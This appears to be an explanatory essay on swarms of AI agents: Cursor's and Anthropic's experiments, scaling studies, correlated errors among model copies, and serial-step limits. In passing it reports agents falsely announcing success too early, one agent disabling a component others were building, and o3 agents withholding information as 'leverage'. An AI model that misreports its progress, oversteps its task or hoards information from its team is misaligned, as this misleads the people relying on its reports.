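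Moonshot reports that the swarm raised K2.5's score on BrowseComp from 60.6% to 78.4%. A single agent with better context management reached 74.9%, so most of the gain didn't require a group. The first version could run up to 100 subagents and make 1,500 tool calls. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* gives the April 2026 version's limits as 300 subagents and over 4,000 calls. Moonshot claimed the same speed for both, about 4.5 times that of one agent, so tripling the maximum number of subagents evidently did little for the advertised speed. Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, a later help page, gives a 3- to 4.5-fold reduction in critical steps for large searches.

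### Cursor's browser and database

Anthropic warned in 2025 that programming suited groups of copies less well than research, because fewer parts of a program are independent. Cursor ran into this difficulty when it tried to build a web browser from scratch. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.5 lost track of what it was doing and kept announcing success far too early. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a first leaderless group that did little better. Its agents claimed tasks in a shared file, and a lock allowed only one agent to edit the file at a time. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, so twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Replacing the lock with a mechanism that rejected edits based on outdated information reduced the waiting. But with nobody responsible for the whole project, agents chose small, safe changes and avoided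 the hard parts.

Lin then separated the roles. A planner wrote a complete plan, an executor gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the problems, but the plan couldn't change during a round. Next, Lin had the executor do the planning too, but with so many duties it paused at random, did the workers' tasks itself and declared the job complete too soon. Cursor arrived at the tree after these attempts.

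The tree ran for about a week without human intervention and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin told the programmer Simon Willison, in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, with about 300 on each machine. Most commits caused no conflicts, because the planners had divided the work well. The browser could display Wikipedia and CNN a little slowly, but it couldn't run JavaScript, the language behind most interactive pages. One agent had switched JavaScript off while others were still building that part. The browser was not built entirely from scratch, since agents had used an existing library for much of the page layout. Another Cursor engineer, Jonas Nelle, told Fortune (2026) that the browser was better than anything earlier models could have made, but not a reason to stop using Chrome.

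For a second project, Cursor gave its agents the 835-page manual of SQLite, a widely used database program, and had them rebuild it in the programming language Rust. They had no access to the original code, the internet or the test suite that Cursor used to grade them. In July 2026, Lin compared the old swarm with a redesigned one, using the same models and the same amount of time. After four hours, the new swarm passed 73% to 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one 11% to 77%. All the new runs eventually passed every test. The difference was clearest with Grok 4.5 in all roles:

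| Grok 4.5 runs | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in about two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 in under two hours | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

The old swarm made about 70 times as many commits, but it was mostly creating conflicts, and Cursor stopped it before the end of the second hour. Its 54 packages included three for SQL, the database's query language, because planners had unknowingly duplicated each other's work.

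The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that Cursor changed its swarm so that planners recorded design decisions in shared documents, and the compiler checked that code linked to them correctly. A neutral agent resolved merge conflicts, and others broke up files that had grown too large. Each reviewer saw different information (a worker's whole record, only its output, or only the code) because no single view caught every error. Agents also kept a short guide to surprising discoveries, which every new agent read at the start. Many of these changes pass information between contexts without every agent having to talk to every other.

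The new runs cost between $1,339 and $10,565, according to Cursor. The most expensive used GPT-5.5 for everything. The cheapest used Claude Opus 4.8 to plan and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 to carry out the work. Opus produced a small fraction of the tokens in that run but accounted for about two-thirds of the cost. A run that used Opus 4.8 for everything cost $5,153. The cheapest run therefore mixed two models, although the GPT-5.5 and Grok runs show that copies of one model can also do the job.

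These are Cursor's own results, and Lin had not yet analysed the published code in depth. The models had also very likely seen SQLite's public source code in training, which makes the task easier than building an unfamiliar database from a manual. Both swarms would have had this advantage, so the comparison is still good evidence that organisation matters. They used the same model, but the run with the better scaffold finished while the other was collapsing. Lin did not test whether a single agent with the same token budget would also have finished.

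### Anthropic's game-building experiment

In experiments published in August 2026, Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a store of code. Anthropic tried five Claude models and three sets of instructions. It told the agents to form teams, told them which teams to form, or made one agent the CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it. Anthropic also provided a forum for 45 agents searching for software vulnerabilities.

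To see how well the agents worked together, Anthropic tracked the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that the swarm merged into the main version. It also measured code sharing, or how much of the files each agent worked on came from other agents, so an agent that worked only on its own files scored zero.

Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, edited the same files but merged few of their changes, often because the changes conflicted. In swarms of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and merged less than half. The merged share fell steeply as the swarms grew. Agents running the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because they kept to their own files, so few changes conflicted. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the most recent of the five models, often edited the same files and still merged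 most of their work.

The three sets of instructions made little difference, whereas a hierarchy rescued Cursor's project. This may be because Cursor built its hierarchy into software that passed tasks down and handoffs up, while the CEO agent in Anthropic's experiment got its authority only from instructions. A forum also does little to divide work when all the agents start at once. In an early run, 18 of 30 agents each created a separate branch of the code under the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

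All the games were poor, including Sonnet 5's. They ran at speeds that didn't suit people, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributed this to the models' poor taste in games, which better coordination wouldn't fix. A compiler can reject broken code and a test suite can grade a database, but these swarms had no comparable check on whether a game was fun.

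## What controlled experiments found when agents were added

Cursor and Anthropic showed that organised groups of agents can do useful work, but neither company gave a single agent the same token budget for comparison. Other researchers have since made that comparison, mostly with fewer than ten agents and on short tasks. Groups did far better than one agent on some tasks and far worse on others.

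Early results suggested that adding agents reliably helps. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post on Google's research blog, Kim and Liu (2026) illustrate this assumption with *More Agents Is All You Need*, a 2024 paper reporting that performance rises with the number of agents. At about the same time, Qian, Xie and colleagues, in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, linked over a thousand agents in networks where work passes from one agent to the next and never loops back. Performance followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off, which they called a collaborative scaling law. But a larger network also does more computing, so a rising curve doesn't show whether the organisation or the extra computing helped.

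### A comparison of five designs

The largest controlled comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The latest version covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a way of organising agents. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All designs had the same prompts and tools. One design was a single agent, and the other four were groups, usually with three workers:

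- Independent agents have no contact, and the software joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- A centralised group has an orchestrator that hands out work and reviews the results.
- A decentralised group holds three rounds of debate among equals.
- A hybrid group has an orchestrator, but its workers can also message each other.

Unlike the repeated attempts behind pass@k, the independent design has no verifier or vote to pick out the right answer. Its results are therefore weak evidence of what many separate attempts can do with a verifier.

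Kim and colleagues matched the designs at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, or roughly 3,600 words, but the match was incomplete. Centralised groups took 27.7 turns on average, against 7.2 for a single agent. Their overall success rate was almost the same as the single agent's, but they had only about a third as many successes per thousand tokens. This suggests that they used about three times as many tokens in total, which would mean the comparison favoured the groups.

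### Which tasks gained and which lost

The table gives the single agent's average success rate on each benchmark and the relative change with two of the group designs. On Finance Agent, for example, a gain of 81% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
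| BrowseComp-Plus | Research across many websites | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office work such as email and calendars | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Financial analysis divides well among several agents. In assessing a merger, for example, one agent can study regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third works out the effect on operations. A single agent with the same budget searched the sources one at a time and covered too few of them.

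Crafting in Minecraft involves almost no work that can be divided among agents. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into place and crafts the wall. The centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the group used much of its budget on messages. All four group designs did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on this benchmark.

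Decentralised groups did best on BrowseComp-Plus and Workbench, with gains of 9% and 6%. Across all benchmarks and group designs, the average change was −0.3%, but individual results included large gains and losses. The results for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are less precise than the others because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

### Saturation and the fitted model

Kim and colleagues also looked for a formula that predicts how well a configuration will do. They fitted a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to the success rate. The factors include the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate on the same task, and measures of coordination such as the number of messages per turn. Two of the terms involve the number of agents and the single agent's success rate, P. Together they make the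 effect of adding agents proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is in standard deviations from its average. The effect is positive when P is low and reaches zero at 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Kim and colleagues therefore conclude that once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, extra agents tend not to help. A strong single agent leaves little room for improvement, while coordination costs as much as before.

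The statistical support for this formula is weak. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that the regression explains a group's success rate, not its gain over one agent. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, so they are not 260 independent pieces of evidence. When Kim and colleagues allow for this, the p-value of the saturation term rises from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. They still call saturation their most robust finding because the single agent's success rate remains a significant predictor on its own, but that only shows that groups do better on tasks where one agent also does better.

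Tests on new data provide better evidence. The first version of the study put the threshold near 45%, using four benchmarks. Kim and colleagues later added two more, and on those the threshold correctly predicted whether groups would help for 15 of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark. They also tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best group, while Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. The two models that scored lower alone gained more, as the threshold implies, although choosing the best of four groups after the fact makes every gain look somewhat larger.

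The full regression has a cross-validated R² of 0.373. This measures how well it predicts configurations left out of the fitting, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A much simpler regression that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the 16 extra terms in the full regression, which include all the measures of coordination, add very little. On benchmarks included in its data, the full regression picks the best design 87% of the time. But it predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three newer models, with a 56% success rate, and the hybrid groups scored only 39% to 44%.

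The study's claims also weakened between versions. The first version covered 180 configurations and four benchmarks, with an R² of 0.513. Adding SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench lowered the R² to 0.373 and shrank the saturation coefficient from −0.408 to −0.236. The penalty for using groups on tasks with many tools shrank from −0.330 to −0.096. The first version also reported that the regression could predict results on a whole unseen benchmark with an R² of 0.89, but the latest version describes this as a challenge. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal scaling principle.

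### How errors spread without a central check

Kim and Liu report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while an orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. The 17.2 figure is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on records of the runs. It does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers, since independent groups failed 63% of the tasks and a single agent failed 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. In the regression, the error-amplification measure had no detectable effect of its own on success.

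Agents sometimes ignored facts they had already established. The rate of this error was 24.1% in independent groups, which is within the range for single agents, and 8.3% in centralised groups. The rate of contradictions was also lower in centralised groups, at 9.1% compared with 16.8% in independent ones. An orchestrator that reads every result can therefore catch many mistakes before they reach the final answer. Hybrid groups also had an orchestrator, but their extra messages led to misunderstandings and conflicts over tasks at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% in centralised groups.

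### Groups of different sizes

Most of the 260 configurations compare one agent with a group of three or four. In a smaller test on two Gemini models, Kim and colleagues varied the size from one to nine. Groups running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with more. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised groups peaked at a smaller size, and centralised groups gained little beyond five agents.

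Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, found a similar rise and fall in groups of one to eight agents that all ran the same model. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading the whole conversation, and then the first agent gave the group's answer. Larger groups have longer conversations, which might make a model less accurate, but the rise and fall remained in a test that added neutral filler to give every group size the same length of text. On abstract algebra questions, groups running Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, were right 60.8% of the time with two agents, 72.6% with four and 64.7% with eight.

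The test had only 17 questions, which each group answered three times, so the three percentages represent 31, 37 and 33 right answers out of 51. Chance could easily produce a difference of four answers. The pattern is more credible because it appeared elsewhere. Groups running Llama-3.1-70B in AutoGen, a different framework for conversations between agents, scored 75% on abstract algebra with four or five agents and 50% with six. Small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters simply got worse as Li and colleagues added agents.

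The conversations suggest why. In one discussion of Aristotle, two or three Llama agents stayed on the subject, but with four or five the conversation filled with apologies and praise, and some agents confused two Greek concepts. With eight, so many agents repeated the correct answer that it became the group's answer anyway. Repetition doesn't correct a long calculation in the same way, because one wrong step can invalidate everything after it. On abstract algebra and competition mathematics, a single agent that reasoned step by step matched or beat the best of these groups.

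Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave larger groups more work, whereas Li and colleagues gave every group one question at a time. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information that other agents might hold. Agents could request and send information without penalty, and all had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. With ideal play, 10 agents completed 204 tasks and 20 agents completed 400.

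| Model | Tasks with 10 agents | Tasks with 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 293 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 187 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75 | 121 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 108 |
| o3 | 34 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 27 |

Output rose for seven of the eight models, but for five of those it less than doubled. Yadav and colleagues also report a steep fall in "pipeline efficiency", the share of tasks an agent submits once it has all the information. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it dropped from 99.8% to 73.2%. But all eight of their figures for 20 agents equal the number of completed tasks divided by the ideal output of 400, so they appear to measure that share instead. By that measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from about 80% to 73%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell further, from about 42% to 20%.

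Some groups did badly because their agents held information back. Ten agents running OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% of the ideal number of tasks, but 95% when software answered every request automatically. In their private reasoning, o3 agents often described information as leverage or a bargaining chip, although they had nothing to gain by withholding it. A small bonus for sharing almost tripled their output. A group can therefore do badly because of how its agents treat one another, and a developer may be able to fix this with little effort.

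Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested groups of up to 32 agents on web development. Total token use rose as agents were added, but tokens per agent fell until the group had about eight agents and then rose again. The experiment measured token use, not software quality, so it doesn't show that eight agents build the best software.

### One agent and several with equal budgets

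Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and five kinds of group the same number of thinking tokens. The questions required finding several facts in sequence, such as a film's director and then the director's birthplace. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for either one agent or a group to do any useful reasoning.

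Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents in a group write from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. The proof is short. Anyone who has C can write the same messages and then make the same decision from them, so access to C can never be worse than access to M alone.

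The theorem assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything in C. Models often overlook details in long or cluttered texts, and Tran and Kiela accept that a group can outperform a single agent when this happens. The theorem also doesn't account for the amount of reasoning a question requires. The axioms of arithmetic already contain all the information in any theorem that follows from them, but finding the proof may take millions of steps. The result therefore applies best to questions where the material fits easily into one context and the reasoning is short.

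Other equal-budget comparisons mostly agree. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a team with separate roles did no better than a single agent when both made the same number of calls to the model. Even with two to three times the computing, the team only tied with the single agent, at 73.9% each. *PACE* (2026) reviews several more studies. Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with majority voting across 23 models and 5,500 runs, and debate often tied or did worse. Nguyen and colleagues found that voting matched or beat debate in 93% of settings. Because voting also uses many copies, these two results only count against having the copies talk to each other.

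*WybeCoder* (2026) is an exception. It generates programs together with proofs that they are correct, using agents that split a proof into smaller goals and share their progress. With GPT-5, giving all the computing to one coordinated group worked better than dividing it between two separate copies of the group, up to about 1,200 calls to the model. For agents that worked in sequence, the corresponding limit was about 22 calls, so a group could use much more computing before starting afresh became better. The work could be divided into parts that a computer could check individually, which neither a debate over a short question nor a three-step crafting task allows.

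### What small groups can show about thousands of agents

Kim and colleagues argue that beyond three or four agents, each one has too little of the token budget left for reasoning. In their data, the total number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. Their formula gives about 157 turns for ten agents, which leaves about 31 tokens per turn from a budget of 4,800. Split among a thousand agents, the same budget would give each fewer than five tokens for the whole task. The limit holds for a budget this small, but large swarms have budgets of millions or billions of tokens, and designs such as Cursor's tree keep communication from growing as fast as it does when every agent reads everything.

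Single agents' average success rates on Kim and colleagues' benchmarks ranged from 32% to 63%, whereas inability arguments concern tasks where a single agent almost never succeeds. Success rates on those tasks are far below the 45% threshold, so saturation gives no reason to expect a group to fail on them too. But a low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that a group will do better. Single agents did about equally well on Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, yet centralised groups gained 81% on the first and lost 19% on the second. How well a task divides seems to matter more than how hard it is for one agent.

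Average scores also don't show which tasks were solved. If one agent and a group each solve half of a benchmark, they may solve the same half or different halves. The averages from these experiments therefore can't show whether even a group of three can solve tasks that a single agent cannot. To find out, researchers would have to compare results task by task and give the single agent many attempts at each task that only the group solved.

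Newer models could change the results in either direction. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, newer models merged far more of their work than older ones, so a group that failed with GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 might succeed with their successors. But a better model also does more on its own, which leaves a group less room to improve on its score on the same benchmark. Testing thousands of current agents therefore requires longer, harder tasks that a single agent usually fails even with a large budget.

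## Why copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes

Copies of one model share their parameters and often their instructions, so they tend to search in the same places and miss the same things. Another agent adds little to a group if it repeats work the others have already done.

In Anthropic's experiments of August 2026, 18 of 30 agents gave their branches of the code the same name, and Anthropic saw many other cases of agents making the same choice. In a fiction workshop with no guidance on subject matter, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic told each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. These agents could communicate, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.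 In another test, agents competing for limited computing capacity flooded the system with programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured this sameness more systematically by giving 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collecting 50 answers to each request from each model. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic. It attributes much, but not all, of the similarity to the shared topic.

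### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a group judges better than one person. Suppose n people vote on a question with two possible answers, each has the same probability p > 1/2 of being right, and whether one person is right is independent of whether the others are. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with n (for odd n) and approaches 1, a result now called Condorcet's jury theorem. If p is 60%, the majority vote of 11 people is right about 75% of the time, and that of 101 people about 98%.

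Voters who never communicate are not necessarily independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that they can still make the same errors because of common causes, such as misleading evidence they have all seen. When copies of a model vote, the parameters and the prompt are common causes of every vote.

For a fixed model, prompt and question, copies answer independently because each makes its own random choices. But the theorem then applies only if the model is right more than half the time on that question, and every model has questions it usually gets wrong. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on the easy half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 30% of the time on the hard half. A single copy scores 60% overall. The majority of a thousand copies is almost always right on the easy half and almost always wrong on the hard half, so the group scores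 about 50%.

### The effective number of opinions

A formula from survey statistics measures how much independent evidence a group's votes contain. Let σ² be the variance of one copy's errors, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two copies. If ρ is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if ρ is 1, they always fail together. The variance of the group's average error is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

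For m independent voters, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent opinions:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As the number of copies grows, the number of independent opinions they are worth approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.2, the limit is five. Ten copies are worth 3.6 independent opinions, 100 copies are worth 4.8 and 1,000 copies are worth 4.98.

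Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give the value of ρ for copies that answer separately:

ρ = (variance of the success rate across questions) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

where p̄ is the average success rate. The correlation is therefore high when a model almost always succeeds on some questions and almost always fails on others. In the example of the easy and hard halves, it is 0.09 / 0.24 = 0.375, so any number of copies is worth at most 2.7 opinions.

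This limit applies to votes and averages, but not to searches in which a verifier can recognise a single success. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 small open models on school mathematics, mostly without letting them reason before answering. A single copy solved 34% of the problems on average. When 30 copies tried each problem, at least one copy solved it 54% of the time, but voting did barely better than a single copy.

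### How often copies fail together

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, gave 6,000 tasks to pairs of instances of Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. One instance failed 39% of the tasks and the other 37%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed about 15%, but both failed 36%. Both failed 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Some of this overlap may have arisen because the second instance worked from the first one's output. But in a smaller test where instances never saw each other's work, the overlap was still 83% to 85%. Having one copy check another's work is therefore likely to be a much weaker safeguard than it would be if the copies failed independently.

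Averaging numerical estimates has a similar limit. If copies share a bias b on a question and their remaining errors are random with variance σ², the expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ²/n

Averaging the answers of more copies reduces only the error that varies from copy to copy, not the bias they share. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked models for rough estimates of quantities in subjects such as physics and geography, and found that shared bias made up about 87% of the squared error. One copy came within a factor of ten of the right answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 33.4% for the average of 30 copies.

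Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two will be on each side in 61% of votes. If a panel of copies almost never splits like this, either the questions are easy or the copies share their errors.

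### Conformity between copies that communicate

Contact can also make agents agree when they start with different opinions. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) tested this with groups of up to 1,000 agents running the same model. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options, assigned at random. One agent at a time then saw everyone else's current choice and chose again. The agents had no instructions to agree.

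For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first option approximately followed

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where m is the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At β = 0 they choose at random. At β = 3.75, an agent that sees a 60–40 split joins the larger side 82% of the time, so a small lead tends to grow.

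The mathematical model predicts that full agreement comes quickly only if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. For most language models, β fell as groups grew, so each had a critical size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its critical size at 1,000 agents.

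These choices had no right answer, so the experiment doesn't show that agents will abandon a correct answer to join a majority. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says the results show "a basic ingredient" of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

Hidden-profile tests have a right answer, but each group member holds only some of the facts that point to it. *Consilience* (2026) recounts that the psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced these tests in 1985, and that a later review found that human groups spend much more time on facts everyone knows than on facts only one member knows. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) gives criteria for a good test of AI agents. An agent with all the facts should be right at least 80% of the time, while agents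 with only their own facts should be right at most 20% of the time before they talk.

In Anthropic's test described earlier, groups of agents usually chose wrongly with every model except Mythos 5, although a single agent with all the facts almost never did. The groups had enough information between them, so the failures came from how they shared and weighed it. Copies may be especially prone to such failures because they are likely to read the shared facts the same way and initially favour the same wrong option.

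An agent that accepts every lone dissenter's claim would do better on hidden profiles but worse with a liar in the group. In a separate Anthropic test, an agent had to choose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5.

### Which kinds of variety help

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, compared several ways of making agents differ. They start from a bound on what any group can learn. If X is the question, Y the right answer and Z everything the agents write, then

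I(Z; Y | X) ≤ H(Y | X)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the answer once the question is known, and the left-hand side is how much of that uncertainty the agents' writing removes. No group can remove more uncertainty than there is, so this limit doesn't explain why copies in particular stop helping so early.

For that, Yang and colleagues add a simple model in which a group has K "effective channels", or separate sources of useful evidence. Each channel uncovers any given missing piece of evidence with probability α, so the uncertainty that remains is on average at most

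(1 − α)^K × H(Y | X)

If α is 0.3, three channels leave at most 34% of the uncertainty and ten leave at most 3%. Copies that reason the same way increase the number of agents but add little to K.

Their experiments used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, seven benchmarks and groups of 2 to 16 agents. Some groups mixed the models. Some gave each agent a different persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician. With voting, the results were:

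| Group | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|
| One model, same instructions | 16 | 65.5% |
| One model, different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Three models, same instructions | 4 | 71.5% |
| Three models, different personas | 2 | 76.9% |

Copies given different personas are still the same model. When the agents voted, personas halved the number of agents needed but raised the best accuracy by only half a percentage point. When they debated instead, 12 agents with personas matched 16 without, and the best accuracy again rose by about half a point. Personas can also add variety that does little to improve accuracy. On a set of science questions, they increased the measured variety of the agents' reasoning about three times as much as mixing models did, but raised voting accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 for mixing models.

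Mixing models produced a much larger gain, but the comparison overstates it because the single-model rows are averages over all three models, including the weakest. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixed groups did no better than their strongest member on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, although a mix of five small models beat each of its members at numerical estimation.

Different models also share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate. On the main set of questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. Changing the prompt or the randomness of the answers made little difference. *Agreement Overstates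 Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten open models that judged chatbot answers, but the ten were still worth only 3.5 independent votes.

Models from the same family usually make more correlated errors than models from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At those correlations, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1.9 independent judges if they came from the same family, or 2.9 if they came from different families. When Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced one of their two Mistral instances with a model from another company that failed about as often, the overlap in failures fell from 90% to 79%. Mixing different models may not become more useful as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate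 models agree more often when both are wrong.

Using a variety of models and coding agents does not remove every shared error. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 study in which 27 people had independently written the same missile-defence program and often failed on the same inputs. The new study collected 48 programs from different coding agents, models and programming languages, and ran each on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many of the programs used the circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle containing them.

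Ron and colleagues then let every possible group of three programs vote. Average failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and two better programs could outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their programs made the same mistake.

There is less evidence on the other ways to vary a single model. Yang and colleagues count access to different tools as a form of diversity, but did not test it. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found that prompting reliably makes answers more varied, but more varied answers are not necessarily more accurate. An orchestrator can also give copies different starting points, much as the agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run took separate approaches. This prevents duplicated work, but not mistakes that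 every copy would make wherever it started.

### When sameness is useful

Copies are also easier to organise than people because they are alike. Instructions that work for one copy will probably work for the others, so an orchestrator doesn't have to learn each agent's strengths and habits. Anthropic points out that an agent "can be forked or repurposed at will". If an agent stops halfway through a task, another copy with the same skills can take over from its notes, whereas a human replacement might know less or work differently.

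Identical choices can help when agents need to match one another. Thirty agents that must all use the same file format benefit if they tend to choose the same one without discussion, although the same tendency causes problems when they need different branch names. The majority-following that De Marzo and colleagues measured could also help a large group settle on an arbitrary convention without a leader. If one copy misreads an instruction, the others probably do too, so a single change to the shared prompt may correct them all.

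## Steps that cannot be done in parallel

Some steps would have to wait for others to finish even if the copies made unrelated mistakes and exchanged messages with no overhead. Nobody can test a program before someone has written it, however many testers are available. These dependencies limit how much faster a group can finish than a single copy.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Suppose one agent needs one unit of time for a project and spends a share s of it on steps that only one agent at a time can do. If n agents divide the rest perfectly, that part takes (1 − s)/n. The speed-up, or how many times sooner the group finishes, is therefore

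S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Under Amdahl's law, the share of a task that must be done serially limits how much extra copies can speed it up. If 5% of the work is serial, 100 copies are 16.8 times as fast as one, 1,000 copies are 19.6 times as fast, and 10,000 copies are just under 20 times as fast. The speedup can't exceed 20 times with any number of copies, because the serial part alone takes a twentieth of the original time.

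Amdahl's law is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, whose 1967 paper contained no equation. Amdahl observed that about 40% of the instructions computers carried out were housekeeping, which apparently had to run in sequence. He thought engineers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds, and concluded that parallel processing could make computers at most five to seven times faster.

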